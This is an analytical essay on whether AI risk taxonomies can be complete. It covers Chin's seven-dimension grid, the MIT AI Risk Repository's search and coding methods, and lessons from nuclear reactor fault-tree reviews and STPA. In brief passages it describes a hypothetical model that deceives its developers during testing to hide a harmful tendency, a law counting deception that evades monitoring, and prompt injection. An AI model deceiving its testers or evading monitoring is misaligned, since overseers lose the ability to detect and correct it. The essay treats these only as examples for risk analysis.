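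This makes one suggestion by Slattery and colleagues doubtful. They propose that regulators might address the human share of risks with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. A regulator who took this literally would be dividing the work according to how other people phrased the risks. It is also unclear whether independent users would classify the risks in the same way, because a single person coded each one, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the team has not yet tested this.

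### Seven dimensions

The Causal Taxonomy's entity dimension does not distinguish one AI system from many. The MIT coders assigned two-thirds of the entries on multi-agent risks to "AI", the same value they gave to a single chatbot that makes things up. Chin uses seven dimensions, including one for this distinction.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, or unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something it should do |
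| Entity | Humans, AI, or a combination |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or one with feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved, or to third parties as well |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Six dimensions with two values each and one with three make 192 combinations. Chin lists countermeasures for each value rather than for each combination, because the scheme is meant to match risks with countermeasures. For example, the countermeasures for intentional risks include checking who the customers are, and those for risks from several agents include mapping how the agents interact.

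Chin then profiles six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and war brought on by an AI race. Only the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a definite value on all seven dimensions. Each of the others has at least one dimension marked "variable", which Chin uses where a dimension is not specifically relevant to the risk.

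If "variable" means that any value will do, the six profiles in Chin's summary table cover 31 of the 192 combinations. Some profiles overlap. A weapons attack has the same profile as a cyberattack by a human, and the two risks differ only in that an AI could also carry out the cyberattack alone. The profile of gradual loss of control is uncertain because Chin's text marks competency and order as variable, while the table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". If the text is right, the six risks cover 40 combinations. In both versions, at least 150 combinations have no example. Chin says that the six risks are not exhaustive and that other useful dimensions may exist. The scheme describes dangers that people already discuss, and nobody has yet used it to search for new ones.

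### Removing combinations that cannot occur

A person could check 192 combinations one at a time. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed general morphological analysis for larger grids. He used it to classify objects in space and to design aircraft propulsion. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied it to advanced AI in 2023.

The method starts like any other grid, with dimensions and their values. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes an ordinary two-dimensional typology as a small morphological model. The method then adds a consistency check, in which the analyst asks whether each pair of values from different dimensions can coexist and removes every combination that contains an impossible pair.

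This saves a great deal of work, because pairs multiply far more slowly than combinations. With *N* dimensions of *v* values each,

combinations = *v*^*N*, and pairs = ½*N*(*N* − 1)*v*².

A grid of seven dimensions with six values each has 279,936 combinations, but only 756 pairs of values to check for consistency. Ritchey reports that this check typically removes 90% or even 99% of a grid. Chin's grid has 192 combinations and would need 96 pairwise judgements.

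Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, separates three reasons for rejecting a pair:

- The two values contradict each other. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, one dimension included building "only in the largest cities" and another included giving everybody shelter of the same quality.
- Experience rules the pair out. A study of disaster planning in Japan rejected the combination of earthquakes and prevention, because nobody can prevent an earthquake. Ritchey is careful to add "yet".
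- Somebody thinks the combination ought not to happen. Ritchey's overview warns analysts to use this reason with care and to label it clearly.

Only a contradiction rules out a pair permanently. A judgement based on experience depends on the state of technology, so in a taxonomy of AI risk it needs a date and a later review. The third reason, that nobody ought to bring a combination about, has hardly any place in a list of risks because using it would remove crimes from the list.

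Wrongly rejecting one pair of values during the check removes 7,776 combinations from the grid of seven dimensions with six values each. Ritchey describes a subtler version of this error. Two dimensions may constrain each other only through a third, and an analyst who also adds a direct constraint between them can rule out combinations that are possible. He advises analysts to keep an open mind about pairs that look implausible or weird, because some of them are discoveries.

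The check can also keep a combination that is impossible. Suppose a builder can be any two of fast, cheap and good, but not all three. Every pair passes the check, so the method keeps the combination of all three.

### Reading an empty cell

An empty cell that passes the check may still be impossible for a reason the analyst missed. It may be possible but too unlikely or trivial for anyone to have written about, as many people would say of Yampolskiy's cosmic ray. Or it may contain a danger that everybody has overlooked, and the exercise is worth doing because it can reveal such dangers.

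A nearly empty cell in the Causal Taxonomy shows how hard it is to tell these apart. "AI, intentional, before deployment" contains less than 2% of the coded risks, which is fewer than 30 entries.

It is logically possible for an AI to create a risk intentionally before deployment. Slattery and colleagues take "deployment" to mean use by end users rather than just by developers. A model still in testing could therefore fall in this cell if it worked out which answers its developers hoped to see and deliberately deceived them by giving those answers to hide a harmful tendency. Yampolskiy's self-improving "seed" AI would belong in the same cell if it knew what it was doing.

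The case seems important, because the developers would release the model based on those test results, so it seems to have been overlooked. Slattery and colleagues worry that too much attention to deployed systems may cause people to miss threats from development itself.

But at least part of the apparent gap comes from how the MIT coders recorded timing. When a risk could arise both before and after deployment, they filed its timing under "other". A document that mentions a model deceiving both its testers and its users would go there. The cell for "AI, intentional, other timing" holds about 3% of the coded risks, more than the nearly empty cell. Among entries about AI systems that pursue their own goals, the team coded 48% as "other" on timing and only 18% as occurring before deployment. An analyst should therefore read the entries in neighbouring cells before concluding that a gap shows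 an overlooked risk.

The sensible procedure is to try to write one concrete case for each empty cell. If nobody can, the analyst records why, so that later readers can challenge the explanation. If somebody can, the analyst then checks whether the case is missing from the literature or has been classified elsewhere.

Empty cells also mean less as a grid grows, because each extra yes/no dimension doubles the number of cells without adding any cases. If the 1,480 coded risks were spread evenly, each of the Causal Taxonomy's cells would hold about 55, so a cell with almost none stands out. Each of Chin's cells would hold fewer than eight. In a grid of 279,936 cells, at least 278,456 would be empty, so no one could infer anything from an empty cell.

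### Missing values and dependent dimensions

If one dimension leaves something out, a grid made by crossing it with others will leave it out too. Chin's entities are humans, AI and a combination of the two, which excludes a cosmic ray as a cause. The MIT coders had the same problem when one document attributed a risk to aliens, which is partly why they have an "other" category. Chin's competency dimension has a similar gap. A data centre that burns a lot of coal harms the climate whether its models work well or badly, so neither "competent" nor "incompetent" describes the cause, and Chin marks it "variable".

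Two values that seem to cover every case can still leave some cases hard to classify. "Before deployment" and "after deployment" suggest a single release, but as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in a continuous cycle. If an update introduces a fault, the fault arises after the product is first deployed but before the updated version is deployed.

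Dimensions can also depend on one another in two ways. The first is statistical. If entity and intent were unrelated in the MIT data, intentional harm by humans would make up about 13% of the coded risks (38% of 35%). The actual share is about 23%, because people who write about human wrongdoing usually mean deliberate wrongdoing. This doesn't harm the taxonomy, because humans also make mistakes, and a coder who knows that the entity is human still has to find out whether the outcome was intended.

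The dependence is worse when the answer on one dimension determines the answer on another by definition, because some cells can then never contain anything. Ritchey defends such dimensions in policy work. The contradiction in the bomb-shelter study arose because one dimension came from an economic and technical study and the other from a government programme, and part of the study's purpose was to find where the two conflicted. That reason rarely applies to a taxonomy of risks. If a grid already has a dimension for intent, and its builder adds one for whether anybody is to blame, defining blame as having intended the harm, the grid doubles in size and half of its cells are impossible.

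## Compiling an inventory from published lists

The compiler of an inventory starts with cases, whereas the designer of a grid chooses dimensions first and then looks for cases to put in the cells. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, the MIT team copied its cases from other people's classifications of AI risk. The team then sorted them twice, once with the Causal Taxonomy and once with a Domain Taxonomy, which groups them by the kind of hazard or harm. Slattery and colleagues described the method in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, in enough detail to show where it could leave out a risk.

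### Finding the documents

The team wanted documents whose main purpose was to propose a classification of AI risks across several places and industries. In April 2024 it searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. A document matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

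- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The search string doesn't contain "machine learning", "language model" or "threat", so it could miss a paper called "A survey of threats from language models". The team could still find such a paper, because it also went through the reference lists of the documents it had accepted, looked up later papers that cited them, and asked their authors and other experts what was missing. Together these searches produced 17,288 different records.

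Two reviewers judged the records by title and abstract. In a trial on 23 records they agreed about 21. They then used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. This saves a lot of reading, but the reviewers have to decide when to stop. They planned to stop once four conditions held:

1. The key papers that they expected to find had all turned up.
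2. They had read at least twice as many records as they estimated to be relevant.
3. They had read more than 10% of the records.
4. The last 50 records they had read were all irrelevant.

The last three conditions were soon met, but only three of the four key papers had appeared. The program had placed the fourth several thousand records further down the queue, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. They switched from a model based on which words a record contains to a neural network that compares the meanings of sentences, and the missing paper was among the first two records it returned. They continued until they had again read 50 irrelevant records in a row, then rechecked some of the records they had rejected.

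The reviewers read 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. The stopping rules are meant to find 95% of the relevant documents, but nobody has measured the share found here. The episode with the key paper is a small test of the first model. One miss in four is too little data to estimate an error rate, but it shows that an important record can come after a long run of irrelevant ones.

The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts. Since May 2024 the team has relied on recommendations, which anyone can submit through a form on its website. It has considered 122 of these and accepted 31. Experts and other recommenders have therefore supplied 40 of the 74 documents, and the database search has supplied fewer than a third. Additions now depend heavily on who knows about the project and what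 they think to suggest.

### Fitting categories to the entries

Five authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet. They kept the name and description each source gave a risk and recorded the page number, so users can check any entry against its source. Two of the 74 documents contained no distinct risks.

To build the Domain Taxonomy, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, the method by which it also turned Yampolskiy's grid into the Causal Taxonomy. Making categories from scratch out of hundreds of entries is slow, and an existing taxonomy will rarely fit all of them. The method starts with an existing taxonomy and repairs it:

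1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Take a batch of entries and assign each one to a category, using the taxonomy's own definitions.
3. Collect the entries that don't fit and look for common themes.
4. Add, rename, split or merge categories to make room for them.
5. Repeat with another batch until every relevant entry has a place.

The team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger of DeepMind and colleagues published in 2022. It was among the most cited works in the collection and one of the broadest, with 20 kinds of risk in six areas. One author then coded the first 777 entries in three rounds, discussing the changes with colleagues after each round.

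The team found the largest gap in the first 100 entries. Weidinger and colleagues had no category for AI systems that pursue goals of their own or fail at their tasks, so the team added a seventh area for safety and performance. It also added subcategories for attacks on AI systems, races between developers, and failures of governance. After the next 100 entries, it reworded labels that applied only to language models and grouped autonomous weapons with other weapons. After the last 577, it split the subcategory for AI that pursues its own goals, because some entries described what a system does and others what it is able to do.

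| Domain | What its subdomains cover | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content, worse performance for some groups | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred personal information, attacks on AI systems | 13% |
| Misinformation | False information, loss of a shared sense of reality | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud | 16% |
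| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human agency | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, inequality and worse jobs, devalued human work, competitive races, weak governance, environmental damage | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, interactions among AI systems | 26% |

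The seventh domain is the largest partly because the team started with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, which was about language models, and put much of what it left out under one new heading. That heading includes the welfare of AI systems, which the team justified by saying that "safety" could also mean the safety of AI from humans. A team that began with a taxonomy of risks from superhuman AI would probably have grouped the same entries under different top-level divisions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens" on everything coded with it.

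The Domain Taxonomy has no residual category. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 entries and set aside the rest, for much the same reasons as with the Causal Taxonomy. Every entry they coded had to go into an existing category, and not all of them fit well. One source, a 2023 paper by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker, classifies the ways AI can harm animals, including harm that people inflict deliberately. Slattery and colleagues' supplement lists the paper under only one subdomain, "environmental harm". The description of that subdomain mentions data centres' energy use and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware, but not animals, so someone looking for cruelty to animals would have little reason to look there.

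### Four versions

The Repository has more than doubled in size since its first release.

| Version | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2, December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| 3, April 2025 | 65 | More than 1,600 | 24 |
| 4, December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The figures for Version 2 come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), and those for Version 3 come from its *Repository Update* (2025). *Repository Update* announces Version 4, but its closing description of the Repository still gives the previous totals. It also reports that Version 4 added about 200 categories of risk, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from more than 1,600 to 1,725 unless the team also removed some entries.

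As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its work listed no release after December 2025. Since then, the project has spent some time on a tool for browsing its datasets together, which it describes in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*.

Anyone citing the Repository should give the version, since the preprint by Slattery and colleagues, last revised in April 2025, still reports 777 risks and 23 subdomains. Citing subdomains by name is also safer than citing them by number. In the *Patterns* article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the Repository's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers.

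The 24th subdomain covers risks from several AI systems interacting, such as collusion between pricing programs. Its description relies mainly on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which the team added to the Repository in Version 3. The Repository had included this kind of risk from the start, because *TASRA* was one of the first 43 documents and *TASRA*'s first type includes the flash crash. But the team had filed *TASRA*'s entries under weapons, competitive races, weak governance and unreliability, and multi-agent risk had no heading of its own until a full report on it appeared.

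### Why 1,725 entries are not 1,725 risks

Slattery and colleagues refer at one point to "1,725 distinct risks". Elsewhere they describe the entries as categories and subcategories of risk, which is more accurate because the same risk can be counted several times.

One reason is that a category and its subcategories are separate entries. The team's examples are the category "privacy risks" and one of its subcategories, "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information".

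The sources also overlap. They include three successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, the interim and final editions of an international report on AI safety, and two versions of one safety benchmark. At least 27 of the 74 documents are reviews of earlier writing, so a risk that appears in ten lists may come from a single original source.

Sources also use different names for the same risk. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) looked for the leaking of personal data in several classifications that auditors use. They found an exact match in AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies, and another in IBM's list, under the name "revealing personal information in output". They found a close match, "Data Privacy", in the list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three lists are among the Repository's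 sources.

Sources also use one name for different things, so merging entries with similar names would not solve the problem. As Slattery and colleagues point out, "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens.

The count also depends on how finely each source divides its subject. The first version averaged 18 entries per document. The nine documents added in Version 3 contributed about 600, or 67 each, and they are unlikely to have found nearly four times as many dangers per document. The count also depends on how much of each source's detail the team copies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that AIR 2024 alone has 314 types of risk. Version 2 gained only about 300 entries from AIR 2024 and twelve other documents combined, so the team evidently did not copy AIR 2024 down to its finest level.

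Nobody knows how many different risks the entries describe. Counting them requires a rule for when two entries refer to the same risk, such as Li and colleagues' test of whether one safeguard would prevent both. Many entries are too short for that test. The entry "Privacy risks," for example, omits what happens and to whom, so a reader cannot tell which safeguard would help.

### What the procedure leaves out

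The team excluded documents that were not in English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. The sources still include an official Chinese framework for AI safety, but 36 of the 74 documents have a corresponding author in the United States or the United Kingdom, and none of the countries that Slattery and colleagues list are in Africa. The inventory could easily be missing a harm that people have discussed only in Swahili or Portuguese.

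The team also excluded work on a single industry, place or category of risk. It added the rule about single categories after registering its plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule makes sense for a survey of broad classifications, but detailed descriptions of failures tend to come from specialists. A paper on all the ways that diagnostic software misreads scans is ineligible, even though a general survey with one line on medical errors is eligible. Slattery and colleagues advise people in a narrow field such as medical diagnosis to use taxonomies made for it.

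The Repository's team has not applied the rule strictly. It included Hammond and colleagues' report, which deals only with interacting AI systems, and Coghlan and Parker's paper, which deals only with harm to animals. Both exceptions improved the Repository, but they make its coverage harder to predict. A user who finds nothing on a specialised subject can't tell whether nobody has classified those risks or somebody has and the team left the work out.

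New risks also reach the inventory late. The team includes only documents that propose a classification, so it excludes a paper that reports a single new problem. It can add that problem only after someone includes it in a broader list and someone else recommends that list to the team. The team cannot include a risk that nobody has written down, however carefully it searches.

The Repository also inherits the weaknesses of its sources. Of the 74 documents, 32 do not explain their methods in any detail, only 12 define "risk", and 27 do not specify what type of AI they mean.

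### How reliable the coding is

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having a second person independently copy and code every entry would have reduced the risk of errors and bias. Since Version 2, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a single author has both copied and coded the entries added in updates. Those make up 948 of the 1,725 entries. Copying mistakes are therefore less likely to be caught, because the person who codes each entry is the same person who copied it.

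The team has not yet tested whether outside coders would classify the entries the same way. They would probably differ in places, because the domains overlap and each entry can go in only one. For example, one coder might file AI-generated disinformation under misinformation and another under malicious use, which would change those domains' shares in the table even though the entries are the same.

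These weaknesses matter little to someone reading through the entries to find risks that a product team has forgotten, even if a few entries are in the wrong subdomain. They matter more when a subdomain's small size is used as evidence that the literature neglects a subject, because that size depends on every coding decision.

Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that the Repository does not record how risks interact, for example how a race between developers might make an unreliable system more likely to reach the public. They add that its upkeep depends on continued support from the institutions involved. The team has promised to announce on the website if it stops updating the Repository.

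### Incident records and invented scenarios

A compiler can also start from past accidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that two of the documents in Version 4 do this. One is a taxonomy based on 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and the other is based on 135 incidents involving chatbots.

An incident record can include an accident that no author of a list foresaw, and the accident itself shows that such harm is possible. But the record cannot include harm that nobody noticed or reported, or harm that has not happened yet. For example, Weidinger and colleagues labelled ten of the 20 kinds of risk in their taxonomy "observed" and the other ten, including fraud and help with writing malicious code, only "anticipated". A record of incidents with language models up to 2022 would presumably have had no category for the anticipated ten.

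Invented scenarios can describe events that have never happened and that no published list mentions. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), from the UK's Government Office for Science, builds its scenarios around five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and who has access to it. However, scenarios are not evidence that the events they describe could happen, and they are limited by the writer's imagination. A language model can write far more of them than people can, but it has probably learned from many of the same published lists.

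The Repository can include both kinds of material, but only after someone has published a classification that covers them. A type of accident that first occurred last month is therefore unlikely to be in it.

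## What logic can settle about completeness, and what it leaves open

A proof of only a few lines can show that a derived taxonomy has a place for every new case. No such proof is possible for a compiled inventory, so the next case may not fit any of its categories.

### The proof

In a finite tree of questions, if at least one of the listed answers is true of every case within the scope at each question it reaches, then every such case reaches a leaf.

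The proof uses induction on the number of questions. It shows that the claim holds for the smallest tree, and that it holds for a tree of any size if it holds for all smaller ones.

1. A tree with no questions is a single leaf containing the whole scope, so every case is already in a leaf.
2. Take a tree with *n* questions, where *n* is at least 1, and suppose the claim holds for every tree with fewer. Pick any case within the scope. At least one answer to the first question is true of it, so follow that branch. It leads to a smaller tree, with at most *n* − 1 questions, whose scope is the cases for which that answer is true. The claim holds for the smaller tree, so the case reaches one of its leaves, which is also a leaf of the whole tree.

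If exactly one answer to each question is true, the same argument shows that each case reaches exactly one leaf, provided the tree is finite. Kaplan and Garrick remarked that an analyst could subdivide pipe breaks forever, and in a tree with endless subdivisions, a case might never reach a leaf.

### What the proof takes for granted

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts that a derived taxonomy is exhaustive has to doubt the supposition that the answers to each question cover every case. Logic guarantees that they do when the two answers are a statement and its denial, such as "a company built this" and "it is not true that a company built this". Most published questions have answers that don't meet this standard.

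The proof also covers only cases within the scope, and legislators set the scope differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Harleen Kaur Sidhu and colleagues, compares how several laws define an incident. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also counts cases where an advanced model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been hurt.

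It isn't always clear what counts as one case, either. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 400 customers the same wrong dose, and an employee notices after the first 50 but keeps quiet. If each customer is a separate case, the first 50 are accidents and the rest are worse, because an employee knew about the error. But the question of what anyone knew has no single answer if all 400 are counted as one case.

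The terms in a question must also apply to the case, so a question about "the creator" doesn't work when a harm has no single creator. The designer can always fix such a question by having "no" cover every case where "yes" is untrue, but then any case the designer failed to foresee also falls under "no".

Vague terms cause a milder version of the problem. Two analysts can agree that a developer expected a one-in-fifty chance of disaster and still disagree about whether that was a "substantial" risk, unless the taxonomy defines the term with a numerical threshold.

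Finally, the proof shows that every case belongs in some leaf, but not that anybody can find out which. Intent is especially hard to establish, because an engineer who plants a flaw and one who overlooks it may write identical code. A taxonomy for real records therefore needs a way to handle unknown answers. The MIT coders put unclear cases under "other". The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of several in use at the AI Incident Database, marks each label as "known" or "potential", as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The second approach seems better because it keeps the annotator's best guess and lets readers discount it.

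### Why adding "other" proves so little

Adding an "other" category makes any list exhaustive, however short, because every case within the scope that fits none of the named categories falls into "other". For example, "privacy violations" and "other" together form an exhaustive taxonomy of AI risk.

If someone deletes a named category from a list that has an "other" category, its cases move to "other" and the list stays exhaustive. A list could lose every useful category this way and still be exhaustive, so being exhaustive is no evidence that a list is any good.

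Derived taxonomies also rely on an "other" category, because each "no" in a tree of yes/no questions covers everything that the "yes" beside it leaves out. If the designer chooses good questions, the "no" branch has a meaning. In *TASRA*, for example, a "no" to the question about expecting a major impact means that somebody underestimated a technology, which at least suggests checking forecasts.

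But people can define a meaningful branch without knowing which failure modes belong in it. Suppose that in 2005 a security engineer had divided software failures into those that somebody intended and those that nobody did. The division would still be exhaustive today, and it would cover prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions to an AI system in a web page or document that the system will read. The engineer would have been able to prove correctly that the division was complete without knowing that such an attack was possible.

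### Fine categories and lasting ones

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Logically, they can. A designer can split any category with a further yes/no question, as many times as she likes, and the taxonomy will keep both properties.

In practice, each extra question gives an analyst another chance to answer wrongly. If she answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, she places 77% of cases correctly after five questions and 60% after ten. Finer categories may therefore contain less reliable information, even though their labels are more specific.

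Logic guarantees that the two parts of a divided leaf cover the whole leaf, but choosing a useful question to divide it by also requires some knowledge of what the leaf contains. For example, to divide "unintended harm" by whether the system confused two units of measurement, somebody has to know, or guess, that systems do that.

Specific categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on methods or technologies, designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". The taxonomy would still be exhaustive, and this could happen even if its designers made no mistakes.

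Categories based on intent and responsibility should last longer, because people can cause harm intentionally or unintentionally with any technology. They are also less helpful to an engineer, who can't tell from "unintended" what to repair. Taxonomy designers therefore have to choose between categories that last and categories that help engineers identify what to fix, or keep two sets. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, partly because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

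Frequent revision would keep the specific categories current, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it makes figures from different years hard to compare. A designer can reduce this problem by only splitting categories, never merging them or moving their boundaries. Readers can then add the new subcategories together to recover the old totals. But they can't divide an old total among the new subcategories without rereading the records, for example to find out how many of last decade's "other" incidents involved transformers.

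### What a committee made of the reactor study

Nuclear engineers argued about completeness decades before anyone published a taxonomy of AI risk. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees together with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the study took three years and $3 million, and some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. Critics attacked its calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

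Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only to a tree's branches. "The pump works" and "the pump fails" cover every possibility, but an analyst also has to list which starting events deserve a tree and what could make the pump fail. Both lists come from engineers' knowledge and imagination.

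The committee proposed a more modest standard, under which analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. It defined a significant omission as one that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. It asked separately whether the study team had known enough to list all the significant accident sequences and whether the team had stopped calculating too soon.

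The committee's members disagreed on the first point. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of a missing type of accident might have begun to appear. The committee recognized none, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unknown sequences could at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence about the combined probability of known and unknown accidents in such a complex system.

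On the second point, the study team claimed that the improbable sequences it had dropped added up to little. The committee had no reason to doubt this claim but had not checked it independently.

Lewis and colleagues also show what can happen when a calculation needs an exhaustive set and nobody can supply one. The study had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. If several models *M* of the rods are plausible, the estimate is

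P = Σ P(*M*) Q(*M*),

where P(*M*) is the chance of failure according to a model and Q(*M*) is the probability that the model is right. This is valid only if the set of models is exhaustive and no two can both be right.

Listing all the models was too hard, so the study used two. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred involves all three rods, the chance is 10⁻⁶. The study multiplied these figures and took the square root to get 10⁻⁹, and the committee wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An ordinary average gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

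Despite this, the committee judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. The NRC later published a handbook on fault trees, in line with that advice. The committee's confidence rested partly on hundreds of reactor-years of relevant experience. Someone judging a taxonomy of risks from advanced AI has much less experience to draw on, because developers replace their models every few months and the worst outcomes on most lists have never happened.

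### A car that will not start

Kaplan and Garrick defended the "other" row on the grounds that the analyst has to give it a probability. An experiment from the same period suggests that people are bad at estimating that probability.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the experiment in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how the researchers showed three groups of college students different versions of a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". The second group's tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third group's lacked the battery, fuel and other-engine branches.

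All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the three branches that the second group could not see. If the second group had allowed for those missing branches, it would have put 46.8% under "other". It put only about 16% there, double the first group's figure, and assigned the remaining 31 percentage points to the three branches it could see.

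The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In another study, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. A shortened list can therefore hide part of a danger and also make the whole danger look smaller.

Later researchers qualified the result. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that people struggle to think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability), that they are unsure which heading a cause belongs under (ambiguity), and that they trust the tree to be complete (credibility). Their results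 favoured the first two.

If ambiguity is part of the explanation, some of the apparent error is only students placing causes under different headings. A student who had no "ignition" heading might reasonably have put a bad ignition switch under "battery". Clearer rules for placing cases would help with ambiguity but not with availability. A printed warning that the list is incomplete evidently doesn't help much either, since the students had one.

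Cars are also an easy test, because most adults have heard of a faulty starter motor and could have thought of one when prompted. A team estimating how much AI risk lies outside its named categories has to allow for failures that nobody has seen.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems that people or computers control. An analyst draws a diagram, called a control structure, of which part controls which, and lists the commands each controller can give. She then asks how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) allows four answers and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The last column below applies them to the pharmacy chatbot from earlier, whose "command" is to refer a customer to a pharmacist.

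| How the command is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking after landing | It never refers a customer whose prescriptions interact |
| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal takeoff | It refers everybody, and urgent cases wait in a queue |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | It refers a customer after she has taken the dose |
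| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed enough | It ends the call before the pharmacist has finished |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The claim can be reconstructed from the fact that somebody either gives a command or doesn't. If the absence of the command leads to a hazard, the case goes in the first row. If the command itself leads to one, the problem may be its timing or its duration, which have their own categories, and any other problem goes in the second row. Leveson and Thomas put commands of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction there. The second row is therefore a residual category for commands that were given, though it is much more informative than a category called "other".

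This taxonomy is about as good as a derived one can be, because its four categories are exhaustive and each is concrete enough for an engineer to start asking questions about a particular machine.

The guarantee still covers only the commands in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how fire would spread between them. Fire was also the risk that the Lewis committee thought the reactor study might have missed. At the pharmacy, one customer came to harm because the chatbot's correct answers gave her no reason to talk to the pharmacist. An analyst would catch that only if the diagram showed conversations with the pharmacist as a control on which drugs people combine.

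The guarantee does not cover causes either. After listing the unsafe commands, the analyst has to explain why each might occur, and the handbook offers lists of possible reasons. The list of physical failures in a controller names two, failure of the controller itself and power failure, and ends with "Etc." *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) later presented a more formal process for this stage, partly so that analysts could review whether their scenarios were complete and find gaps.

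### Knowing where to look

A defender of derived taxonomies can accept all of this and still argue that the categories only need to show people where to look for failure modes, not identify every one. An engineer who works through the four rows for every command will ask about cases that never came up in an accident report.

The engineering record supports her. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees even where data were too poor for reliable probabilities, because the trees still showed how accidents could unfold. They also complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the reactor study's finding that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error were important sources of risk. Six months later, in March 1979, all three contributed to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A routine disturbance led to a valve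 sticking open, coolant escaped through it, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

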